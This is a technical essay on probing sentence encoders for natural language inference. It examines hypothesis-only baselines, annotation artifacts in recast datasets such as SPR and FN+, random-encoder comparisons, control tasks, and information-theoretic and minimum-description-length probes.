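The model that never saw a context did better than every translation encoder on SPR, FN+ and MNLI. On SPR it also beat White and colleagues' network, which was trained on both sentences and scored 80.6%.

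The comparison with the hypothesis-only model shows how much of each dataset a model can answer without reading the context, so a score of 74% on SPR is no evidence that the classifier compared two sentences. The comparison doesn't show that the translation encoders contain less information than the hypothesis-only model. That model started from word vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and its LSTM was trained on the entailment labels, while the translation encoders stayed frozen.

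### A baseline for each SPR property

In the SPR pairs, the hypothesis template alone partly predicts the label. "X was stationary during the killing" is almost always labelled "not entailed", whoever X is, and "X existed during the killing" is usually labelled "entailed". The majority baseline of 65.4% doesn't account for this because it assigns the same label to all sixteen properties. A better baseline would assign each property its most common label.

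Poliak and colleagues publish the majority figure for each property but no overall score for this rule. It is easy to calculate. White and colleagues state that every property appears equally often in the test data, so the overall score is the plain average of the sixteen majority figures, which add up to 1,195.9:

$$\frac{1195.9}{16} \approx 74.7$$

Two checks support the figure. Averaging each encoder's sixteen property scores in the same way gives 72.7 for Arabic, 74.2 for Spanish, 73.5 for Chinese and 73.1 for German, which are close to the overall scores in the paper. The majority figures that Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues report for the development set average 74.9.

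The best encoder score on SPR is 74.2%. With the linear classifier, the encoders beat the single majority label by 6.7 to 8.8 points but trail the property baseline by 0.5 to 2.6 points. No encoder beats the property baseline, although the half-point gap for Spanish could be chance.

The claim that translation encoders capture proto-roles best depended on that lead, because SPR was the only recast dataset with a clear one. Without it, the overall scores give no reason to rank proto-roles above paraphrase or pronouns. The six properties on which the encoders beat the baseline are still some evidence that they capture proto-roles, because a classifier has to tell participants apart to beat a property's own majority label, and it can't do that from the template alone.

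The property baseline also helps explain the encoders' two worst results. "Entailed" seems to be the more common label for four properties (existed before, existed during, existed after, and was used in the event). If so, and if "not entailed" is more common for the other twelve, 34.6% of pairs overall would be entailed, which matches the test set. The encoders fell about 20 points short of the baseline on two of these four properties. A classifier that only partly recognised the template, and otherwise tended to predict SPR's more common label, "not entailed", would fail on just these properties.

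### What an SPR hypothesis gives away

On the development set, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.2%, 11.3 points more than the property baseline. Those extra points must come from the rest of the hypothesis, mainly the participant. The model correctly classified experts and Mr. Falls as sentient and a campaign as not sentient. It failed on expressions such as "Some" and "Each side", which don't indicate what they refer to.

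The next table shows how many percentage points each approach scored above or below the majority-label baseline for each property. The hypothesis-only figures come from the development set, which has 956 hypotheses for each property, and the encoder figures are averages over the test set.

| Property of the participant | Hypothesis only | Translation encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Was aware | +28.8 | +15.7 |
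| Was used in the event | +24.6 | −20.5 |
| Existed as a physical object | +22.6 | +6.5 |
| Chose to be involved | +22.5 | +10.4 |
| Caused the event | +19.0 | +8.7 |
| Was sentient | +18.1 | +5.2 |
| Existed before | +14.3 | +3.7 |
| Changed | +7.3 | −2.0 |

The hypothesis-only model gained less than 7 points on each of the other eight properties, so all six of the encoders' successes are among the seven properties that are easiest to guess from the hypothesis. The encoders may do well on these properties because they are easy to guess, rather than because they are agent-like. This explanation fits physical existence better, since whether something is a physical object is usually clear from the noun.

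White and colleagues' SNLI-trained network made few errors on stationarity and change of possession, and they suspected that the words for the participant might give the answer away. Label imbalance is a simpler explanation. Always guessing the most common label is right 96.3% of the time for stationarity and 93.9% for change of possession, and the hypothesis-only model barely improved on this.

An SPR hypothesis also names the event. White and colleagues' examples include "He changes location during the turning", which is entailed, and "He changes location during the marketing", which is not. Because the hypothesis already gives the participant, the property and the event, the main thing left for the context to supply is the participant's role in the event, which is what SPR was meant to test. For example, "The virus caused the killing to happen" doesn't show whether the virus killed or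 died.

The linear classifier could not match a role in the context to the person named in the hypothesis, because a context shifts the scores of all its hypotheses equally. This is true whether the encoder stores proto-roles or only syntax.

Knowing that experts are sentient is still knowledge of meaning. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues accept that a model using such regularities is not strictly wrong, and they distinguish this bias from a quirk in the data. But this knowledge is about a single word, so a probe on the vector for "experts" could test it directly, without sentence pairs.

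### Word choice in MNLI and grammar in FN+

Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses to fit a given label, as they had for SNLI, and their habits are easiest to see in SNLI. For each word $w$ and label $l$, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues calculated

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

Of the 108 hypotheses containing "sleeping", 88% contradicted their context, as did all 52 containing "Nobody". Captions usually describe people doing something, so saying that those people are sleeping is an easy way to write a false hypothesis. The hypothesis-only model reached 69.0% on SNLI. Its lower score on MNLI may reflect the greater variety of texts.

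FN+ has few frequent words that give the label away. Its clue is grammar, because many of the false substitutions also break the sentence.

The hypothesis-only model answered "not entailed" for 76% of the FN+ hypotheses with that label and for 56% of the entailed ones. To see what it was responding to, the researchers read 200 hypotheses, 50 for each combination of correct label and prediction:

| Correct label | Model's prediction | Grammatical |
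|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Entailed | 88% |
| Entailed | Not entailed | 68% |
| Not entailed | Entailed | 38% |
| Not entailed | Not entailed | 20% |

Of 100 hypotheses whose correct label was "entailed", 78 were grammatical, compared with 29 of 100 whose correct label was "not entailed". Within each label, the model was also more likely to predict "entailed" when the hypothesis was grammatical.

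Weighted by how often the model produced each of the four groups, these percentages imply that about 77% of entailed hypotheses and 24% of the others are grammatical. Labeling every grammatical hypothesis "entailed" and the rest "not entailed" would then score about 76% on FN+, nearly as much as the 80.5% of White and colleagues' network. Much of that network's apparent skill at recognizing paraphrases could therefore have come from detecting whether the hypothesis was grammatical.

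However, the same percentages imply that only about 47% of all FN+ hypotheses are grammatical, whereas the annotator for White and colleagues accepted 77 of 100. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so the two checks probably used different standards. This leaves the size of the effect uncertain, though its direction is clear. If sentences such as "Friday had beautiful forecast" failed the stricter check, part of the "grammar" clue is really about meaning.

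### Why DPR resists

The hypothesis-only model gave every DPR pair the same label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues point out that DPR should instead favour such a model as much as possible, because each hypothesis repeats its context except for the pronoun.

The twin sentences explain much of this, because they balance each word across the two labels, so that only a combination such as a bee wanting pollen indicates the correct label. DPR has about 2,000 training pairs from which to learn such facts.

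DPR's small training set is also a reason for caution. The hypothesis-only model failed to beat the majority baseline on four of the ten datasets, each of which has at most about 10,000 pairs. DPR's score shows that it lacks clues simple enough to learn from so few examples, but not that the context is necessary. A model with enough world knowledge could answer many of the pairs from the hypothesis alone.

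### Does the method survive?

Poliak and colleagues knew of these results when they published the translation experiment, since Adam Poliak and Benjamin Van Durme worked on both papers. They reply that the clues reveal problems with the recast datasets but do not invalidate the approach. Because of the findings, they must reconsider the majority baseline and how much they can conclude from these data.

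This is a reasonable defence of the method. Recasting doesn't require ungrammatical negatives or revealing nouns, and the same procedure would work with a better dataset. But the paper doesn't work out how reconsidering the baseline affects its results. If the hypothesis-only score replaces the majority label as the baseline, the best encoder is 12 points below it on SPR, 3 points below on FN+, 6 to 8 points below on MNLI, and level with it on DPR. None of the four datasets then provides evidence that the encoders support inference from one sentence to another.

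That replacement is also too harsh, because it sets a frozen encoder against a trained one. The closest control would keep the frozen encoder and give the same type of classifier only the hypothesis vector $u$. The chain rule for mutual information shows what this would measure:

$$I(y; v, u) = I(y; u) + I(y; v \mid u)$$

The first term on the right is what the hypothesis vector reveals by itself. The second is what the context vector $v$ adds once $u$ is known, and only this part bears on inference between sentences. A score from both vectors mixes the two. Poliak and colleagues don't report a score for the hypothesis vector alone, though it would need no new translation model and very little computing. For SPR, where the linear classifiers scored about 73% with both vectors, the control could come out in three ways:

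- *About 73%.* The classifier gained nothing usable from the context, and the SPR result is about templates and nouns.
- *Clearly lower.* The context helped. With a linear classifier, though, it could only have helped by shifting all the hypotheses for a sentence together, for instance because sentences about people have more aware participants. Evidence about roles would require the same comparison with interaction features.
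- *Clearly higher.* The 1,000 extra inputs from the context did harm, probably through overfitting. This is more likely on FN+, where the linear classifiers scored below the majority baseline.

A score near 73% seems most likely. Interaction features let a classifier match a participant to a role, but they changed the SPR scores by at most 1.5 points, raising them for two encoders and lowering them for two. If the context vectors held a lot of usable information about roles, those features should have helped more consistently.

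### Clues in the Diverse NLI Collection

By the time Poliak and other co-authors recast thirteen more datasets for the Diverse NLI Collection, they had made the hypothesis-only model part of the procedure. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues take whichever is higher, its score or the majority label, as the baseline. They trained InferSent on each dataset from scratch, once with both sentences and once with only the hypotheses:

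| Phenomenon or source | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 50.00 | 91.48 | 92.50 | +1.02 |
| Event factuality | 50.00 | 69.14 | 83.07 | +13.93 |
| Relations between entities | 59.53 | 64.78 | 61.89 | −2.89 |
| Puns | 50.00 | 60.36 | 60.36 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| VerbCorner | 50.00 | 76.82 | 88.60 | +11.78 |
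| MegaVeridicality | 66.67 | 77.83 | 85.96 | +8.13 |
| VerbNet | 53.66 | 46.00 | 46.00 | 0.00 |

VerbCorner, MegaVeridicality and VerbNet test inferences that depend on verbs and their grammar.

The context contributed only one point of the 92.50% score on named entities. "Hong Kong" appears 130 times in the training set and is always a location, so the model can learn the answer to "Hong Kong is a location" from the name alone. Since named entities dominate the collection, an encoder could get a high overall score mostly by remembering names.

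The pun pairs have the same template clue as SPR. The name in "Kim heard a pun" is random, so the only useful information in the hypothesis is whether it contains "did not". If about 60% of the source sentences are puns, a model that always accepts "heard a pun" and rejects "did not hear a pun" will be right about 60% of the time, even though the two labels are perfectly balanced overall.

Several of the zeros in the last column reflect too little training data. When the researchers first trained InferSent on the whole collection and then on one dataset at a time, accuracy with both sentences rose to 93.17% on puns and 81.00% on sentiment, while the hypothesis-only scores stayed at 60.02% and 46.83%. On VerbNet, however, the hypothesis-only score rose from 46.00% to 68.90%, well above the majority baseline. VerbNet's hypotheses therefore contain clues that a model trained only on its small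 set of examples had not learned. DPR could also contain clues that were missed for this reason.

A low score without the context can also result from a model favoring some labels, even if the data contain simple clues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset covering Southeast Asian culture, two language models get F1 scores between 21 and 29 without the context, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing, and the paper concludes that the data are robust against such clues. But if F1 is averaged over the three labels, a model that always gives the same answer scores only about 17 on balanced data, so a score of 25 may just mean that the model favors some labels. A model also can't learn the quirks of a dataset's hypotheses unless it has trained on them.

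### Clues that need both sentences

Hiding the context can't reveal a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that seem to predict entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the context. In MNLI's training data, this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261.

The HANS test set includes pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but the first does not entail the second, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that did well on MNLI labeled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. On the pairs where this label was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem.

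Word overlap is less of a concern for the recast datasets. FN+ and DPR hypotheses repeat almost the whole context whatever their label, and SPR uses the same templates for both labels. A linear classifier on two concatenated vectors can't measure overlap, because that requires comparing the sentences. A classifier with interaction features can, so its MNLI scores also need to be checked for the effect of word overlap.

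HANS also avoids the weakness of DPR's hypotheses. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that are plausible in any combination, so sentences like "The book read the student" can't appear, and a model can't infer the answer from how plausible the hypothesis is.

### Removing the clues

Having language models write new hypotheses makes the label easier to predict from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually as a contradiction. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may repeat themselves less, but generated pairs need the same hypothesis-only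 test as any others.

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the training. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from the idea of predicting the context $P$ from the hypothesis and label, which no clue in the hypothesis can help with. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H).$$

They treat the last term as constant. Training then rewards the model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalises it to the extent that the hypothesis alone predicts the label. In one version, a second classifier learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector, and the encoder receives the reverse of that classifier's gradient, which pushes it to discard the information the classifier uses. Another version does something similar with randomly swapped contexts.

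The researchers trained on SNLI and tested on other datasets, including the three recast ones. With swapped contexts, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 65.4% on SPR and from 50.9% to 57.0% on FN+. But always answering "not entailed" scores 65.4% on SPR and 57.5% on FN+, so a model that merely gave that answer more often would improve in the same way. On DPR, accuracy stayed near 50%. The researchers also warn that clues can remain in a representation after a classifier has stopped detecting them.

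A more basic objection to using this method for a probe is that its training changes the encoder, which would then no longer be the translation encoder that the researcher wanted to study.

Reweighting the examples avoids that, since it affects only the classifier. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives each training pair a weight of roughly

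$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5}},$$

where $c$ is the confidence of a hypothesis-only model. Pairs with an obvious clue count for less. On SNLI, accuracy barely changed, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The evidence is weak. The paper gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%, and labels its test of different weightings as simulated. On a dataset with two labels, $c$ is never below 0.5, so the largest weight is only about 2.8 times the smallest. Pairs with strong clues would still have plenty of influence.

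The most promising repair is to keep each hypothesis and change the context until the label flips. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automated this for SNLI. A score first picks out phrases that are both frequent and strongly tied to one label:

$$\log \text{count}(w, l) \cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

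"Nobody is" ranks first for contradiction, appearing 1,784 times, always under that label. A language model then makes a small edit to the context. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", adding "inside" to a caption about boys on a trampoline changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Language models check each edit using two other prompts, and only unanimously approved edits are kept.

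A model that sees only the hypothesis must give both versions the same answer, so it can get at most one right. Its accuracy on the new validation pairs was 49.3%, close to the maximum of 50%, compared with 61.6% on the original SNLI data. An ordinary model that also sees the premise got both versions right for 63.5% of the pairs, and for 81.0% after further training on a mixture of edited and original examples. The same procedure produced the training and validation pairs, so some of that improvement may be specific to this style of editing.

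SPR could use the same idea without a language model, by pairing each of the sentences "The virus killed the antibody" and "The antibody killed the virus" with both hypotheses about who caused the killing. Only the participant's role would then predict the label, not the nouns, the property or the event. A linear classifier on joined vectors can get at most three of these four pairs right, because they form the crossed pattern. Repairing SPR this way therefore also requires replacing the 2018 classifier with one that has interaction features or a hidden layer.

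## Whether the score belongs to the encoder or the classifier

Suppose someone repairs SPR so that only a participant's role predicts the label, and a translation encoder then scores 80%. Learning to translate may still have contributed nothing to that score. The encoder may only have passed on which words each sentence contains and their rough order, and the classifier may have learned the rest from thousands of labelled pairs.

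The simplest way to test whether the score belongs to the encoder or the classifier is to repeat the experiment with an encoder that was never trained to translate. Poliak and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one with averaged word vectors.

### Encoders that never learned anything

An untrained LSTM's weights are random but fixed, so it always produces the same vector for the same words in the same order. A classifier trained on enough examples can learn to extract information from these vectors.

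Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the encoder's training. They trained LSTM encoders on the same English text for different tasks, including translation into German and language modelling (predicting the next word), and compared them with LSTMs with random weights and word vectors. A classifier with 1,000 hidden units received the encoder's state at one word and predicted either that word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 categories describing how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied the amount of labelled data used to train the classifier. The table gives accuracy for the first LSTM layer, with encoders trained on 5 million sentences.

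| Task and share of labelled data | Most common tag of each word | Untrained | Translation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

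With all the labelled data, training the encoder to translate raised part-of-speech tagging scores by only 2.2 points and supertagging scores by 6.2. With 1% of the data, the gains were about 18 and 20 points. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with plenty of data recognises the neighbouring words and memorises which combinations go with which tag. They tested this by training classifiers to identify a nearby word from the encoder's state, and the untrained encoders did better at this than every trained one, even though they did worse at tagging.

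Tagging is still a task about single words. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested random encoders on whole sentences, including the entailment pairs of SICK. They started from pretrained word vectors and trained only a linear classifier on top:

| Encoder | Size of sentence vector | SICK accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, pooled | 300 | 78.7 |
| Word vectors, randomly projected and pooled | 4,096 | 82.7 |
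| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network (another random recurrent network) | 4,096 | 83.1 |
| SkipThought, trained to predict neighbouring sentences | 4,800 | 79.5 |
| InferSent, trained on entailment | 4,096 | 84.1 |

InferSent was trained on hundreds of thousands of entailment pairs, yet it beat the best random encoder by only one point. SkipThought scored below all three large random encoders, although it used older word vectors.

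Wieting and Kiela then made the word vectors random too. They tried several ways of drawing the random numbers, and the best SICK accuracy fell 1.4 points, from 83.5% to 82.1%, compared with an average loss of 5.4 points over ten tasks. A word that appears in both sentences has the same vector in each, so a classifier can measure overlap without knowing what the word means. An entailment score above 80% therefore doesn't require an encoder that represents meaning.

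Training mattered more when the task depended on word order or on whether a word fitted its sentence. One test replaced a noun or verb in some sentences with another, much as FN+ does, and the classifier had to detect the change. The random encoders scored between 49.5% and 49.7%, InferSent 53.0% and SkipThought 54.5%. Even with the trained encoders, the classifier could barely detect the replacements, which makes the translation encoders' low FN+ scores less surprising.

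### Running the comparison on recast pairs

For SPR, FN+ and DPR, three substitutes for the translation encoder would be useful, each with the same classifier and the same data split:

- *Averaged word vectors* from the translation model. These ignore word order, so any success must come from which words are present.
- *The translation model's word vectors with random LSTM layers above them.* This adds word order. If the real encoder does better, its LSTM layers have learned something useful about combining words.
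- *A fully random encoder.* The gap between this and the previous one measures what the trained word vectors contribute.

The comparison should be fair in size as well. Wieting and Kiela recommend projecting the pooled word vectors to the same number of dimensions as the encoder being tested. With averaging and the 2018 linear classifier, this would make no difference in principle. If $\bar{e}$ is the average word vector and $W$ the random projection, then

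$$a \cdot (W\bar{e}) = (W^\top a) \cdot \bar{e},$$

so any score that the classifier can compute from the larger vector, it can also compute from the original. The projection matters with max pooling or interaction features.

Random encoders also vary in quality. When Wieting and Kiela drew the LSTM's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its SICK accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.2%. Someone who compares a trained encoder only with a badly initialised random one will overestimate what training achieved.

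On SPR, the averaged vectors would probably do well, because the nouns alone are enough to predict many labels. If they matched the translation encoders on awareness and volition, the most promising part of the 2018 results would reflect information about nouns. On FN+, an untrained encoder might outperform the translation encoders, since it preserves the identity of words better. This would show that the classifier could use the information and that learning to translate had made the swapped word harder to find. These comparisons would reveal little on DPR, because the translation encoders scored 50%.

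SPR and FN+ are large datasets, and untrained encoders score better when the classifier has plenty of training data. It would therefore be worth repeating the comparison with 10% and 1% of the sentences. The paper should sample sentences and keep all their pairs, because a random 1% of the SPR pairs could still cover more than a thousand participants.

This check does not remove clues from the data. Both encoders can benefit from a hypothesis that contains clues to the label, and a trained encoder may make those clues easier for the classifier to use, so it could score higher for reasons unrelated to proto-roles. Equal scores are also ambiguous, because the classifier may reach them in different ways.

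### Control tasks

Another approach keeps the encoder and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If the draw made "ran" a noun, then every "ran" in the corpus counted as a noun, whatever the sentence. Such a control task has two defining features. The label depends only on the word (structure), and it was drawn independently for each word (randomness). No encoder can have learned these labels from language, so a probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define

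$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They probed ELMo, a language model made of bidirectional LSTMs. These are the results for its first layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

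The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large one could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer barely lowered the score on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also separate encoders with nearly the same accuracy. A linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that used ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained network's vectors but had to use something else in the second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

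*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, criticises selectivity. It points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so the measure rewards probes for being bad at memorising. Speakers also memorise the words of their language, and it isn't obvious why a probe should be penalised for doing the same. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. This made it the least selective probe tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the encoder contributes if its vectors make words easy to identify.

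### Control labels for sentence pairs

Barez and colleagues describe control tasks more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. For single words the difference hardly matters, but for sentence pairs it decides whether the control measures anything. Let $o$ be the share of test items that never occurred in training, and $m$ the share of the most common label. A perfect memoriser gets all the familiar items right and guesses the most common label for the rest, so its accuracy is

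$$1 - o(1-m).$$

Most words in a test set also occur in training, so $o$ is small and the memoriser can score close to 100%. But whole sentence pairs almost never recur, so $o$ is close to 1. At $o = 1$, the memoriser scores $m$, and selectivity is just the margin over the majority baseline.

Something like this happened in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025), which probed a frozen multilingual model for whether a question was a yes-no question and shuffled the labels as a control. Its version of selectivity divides the difference between the probe and control accuracies by the control accuracy. For English, a probe accuracy of 97.3% and a selectivity of 0.95 imply a control accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing.

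A control for sentence pairs therefore has to attach its labels to something that recurs. In SPR, the participant's noun and the property both do:

1. Identify the main noun of each participant, such as "antibody", and the property in the hypothesis, such as awareness.
2. For each combination of noun and property, draw a random label. Use the share of entailed labels that the property really has.
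3. Give that label to every pair with the same combination, in training and test data, whatever the context.
4. Train the same classifier on these labels and subtract its accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones.

Step 2 leaves each property's majority baseline roughly unchanged. A classifier that recognises only the template scores about 75% on both tasks, so subtracting one score from the other removes the template's effect. Since some nouns in the test set will be new, the highest score that memorisation can reach has to be reported too. If half the combinations were new and $m = 0.75$, a classifier that memorised perfectly would score 87.5%.

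A linear classifier complicates this design. Random labels for nouns and properties contain many more of the crossed patterns that it can't learn by itself than the real SPR labels do. The control accuracy would be low partly for this reason, so selectivity would look better than it should. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe didn't have this problem because it only had to connect one word with one label.

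*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that would suit SPR well. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of thought will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising positions. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the second control in all 50 cases examined, so they had learned more than position.

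In SPR, the property could replace position. Shuffling the labels among all the awareness pairs, then among all the volition pairs, and so on, preserves only what the templates reveal about the labels. The real score minus the shuffled score then measures how much the classifier gains from telling participants apart.

Random labels are harder to use with the other recast datasets. In FN+, labels could be assigned according to the substituted word, such as "labor", where that word occurs in several sentences. In DPR, a coin toss for each context could decide which candidate counts as correct, but accuracy on the new contexts in the test set would stay at 50% whatever the classifier had memorised, so only its accuracy on the training pairs would be informative.

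Control tasks also miss real regularities that make a dataset too easy. The word "experts" does refer to sentient beings, and a control task's random labels remove that link, so a probe that detects only which nouns refer to people will look highly selective. Baselines that use surface features can help reveal this problem. Kokot and Poelman trained simple classifiers on TF-IDF features, which are counts of the word pieces in a sentence, with rarer pieces weighted more heavily. In English, the best of these classifiers scored 83.6%, compared with 97.3% for the neural probe. In Arabic, which has an explicit particle for yes-no questions, a classifier using these counts scored 97.4% and the probe 85.7%. The counts also gave the highest selectivity on four of seven measures of sentence complexity. A similar classifier on SPR hypotheses would be easy to add alongside the hypothesis-only baseline.

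### Can an encoder add information?

Pimentel and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to probing. Write $S$ for a context and hypothesis, and $v$ and $u$ for their vectors. The encoder computes the vectors from the sentences alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(y; S) \geq I(y; v, u)$$

The vectors cannot hold more information about the label $y$ than the sentences do. If the encoder gives every sentence a different vector, the vectors cannot hold less information either, because in principle someone could reconstruct the sentences from them. Pimentel and colleagues consider this condition mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same one.

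Under that condition, a translation encoder's sentence representation contains exactly as much information about proto-roles as the English sentence, whether or not the encoder has been trained. So a high SPR score can't show that learning to translate added this information, and a low FN+ score can't show that information is missing. The condition fails for averaged word vectors and for translation models that replace all rare words with the same symbol.

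Pimentel and colleagues conclude that if the aim is to estimate information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether the encoder represents the structure or the probe merely learned the task. They also propose comparing representations by their gain,

$$\mathcal{G} = H(y \mid \text{baseline}) - H(y \mid \text{representation}),$$

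which is how much less uncertainty about the label remains with the representation than with a simpler baseline computed from it. They tested BERT, a language model, against fastText word vectors, which ignore context. For grammatical relations in English, 1.00 bit of uncertainty remained with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. The gain of 0.55 bits is about 12% of the original 4.48 bits, and it was the largest of the eleven languages.

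For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain was negative in six languages. The true gain in information can't be negative, because BERT's vectors determine the word and therefore the fastText vector. The probes had failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors, so a method designed to measure only information was partly measuring how easy that information was to extract. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) adds that changing the labels, as in a control task, and changing the representation, as in this comparison, are equivalent ways of controlling a probe if the control is randomised.

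The inequality refutes the idea that an encoder creates information, but few people who probe encoders rely on that idea. An encrypted sentence contains all the information in the original for anyone who can recover the key, but it would still be a poor representation of who killed whom. A translation model's decoder has limited size, so it can use information only in some forms. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend studying how easily information can be extracted. They warn that the number of layers in a probe is a bad measure of that ease, because a single hidden layer with enough units can represent almost any function.

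### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the sentence vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and 0.1 takes 3.3 bits.

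Bob also needs the probe. In the online version of the code, Alice never sends it. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$, the total is

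$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns quickly saves bits in the early blocks, so the total reflects how many examples it needed as well as how good it became.

Take 800 pairs with two labels and two imaginary encoders, A and B:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
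|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 pairs | 0.6 | 60 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 pairs | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–800 | 400 pairs | 0.4 | 160 | 0.6 | 240 |
| All | | | **420** | | **620** |

Describing the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Even if both encoders led to the same accuracy after training on all 800 pairs, the labels are easier to extract from A, because its probe learned the pattern from fewer examples.

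Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for weights that need high precision. A large probe with many precise weights therefore has a long code even if it is accurate.

Both codes revealed a failure that accuracy had missed. On ELMo's word-level layer, a large probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones, so judging by accuracy, the layer appeared to represent the random labels better. With the online code, however, the real labels took 173 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 302.

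Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's upper layers with random weights. Two of their tasks resemble the recast datasets. Semantic role labelling asks, for example, whether a phrase is the agent of a verb, and coreference asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing. These are the results for the first layer above the word vectors, with lengths from the online code:

| Task | Word-level layer | Random layer | Trained layer |
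|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 81.1%, 381 kbit | 84.4%, 365 kbit | 91.9%, 212 kbit |
| Coreference | 89.9%, 60 kbit | 90.7%, 65 kbit | 92.9%, 51 kbit |

Training shortened the code for semantic roles by 42% and for coreference by 22%. The random layer gave slightly higher coreference accuracy but a longer code, so the extra accuracy was harder to extract. The variational and online codes usually agreed, but on coreference with the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was 10 kilobits shorter for the trained one.

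Applying this to recast pairs requires a baseline that accounts for label frequencies. A code based only on how often each SPR property is entailed needs 0.74 bits per label, judging by the label frequencies in the test set, or about 91,000 bits for the 123,000 training pairs. A code of 95,000 bits would therefore be shorter than the uniform code's 123,000, but would not show that the encoder captures anything about participants. Each block should also contain whole sentences, so that the probe can't use some of a participant's labels to predict the others.

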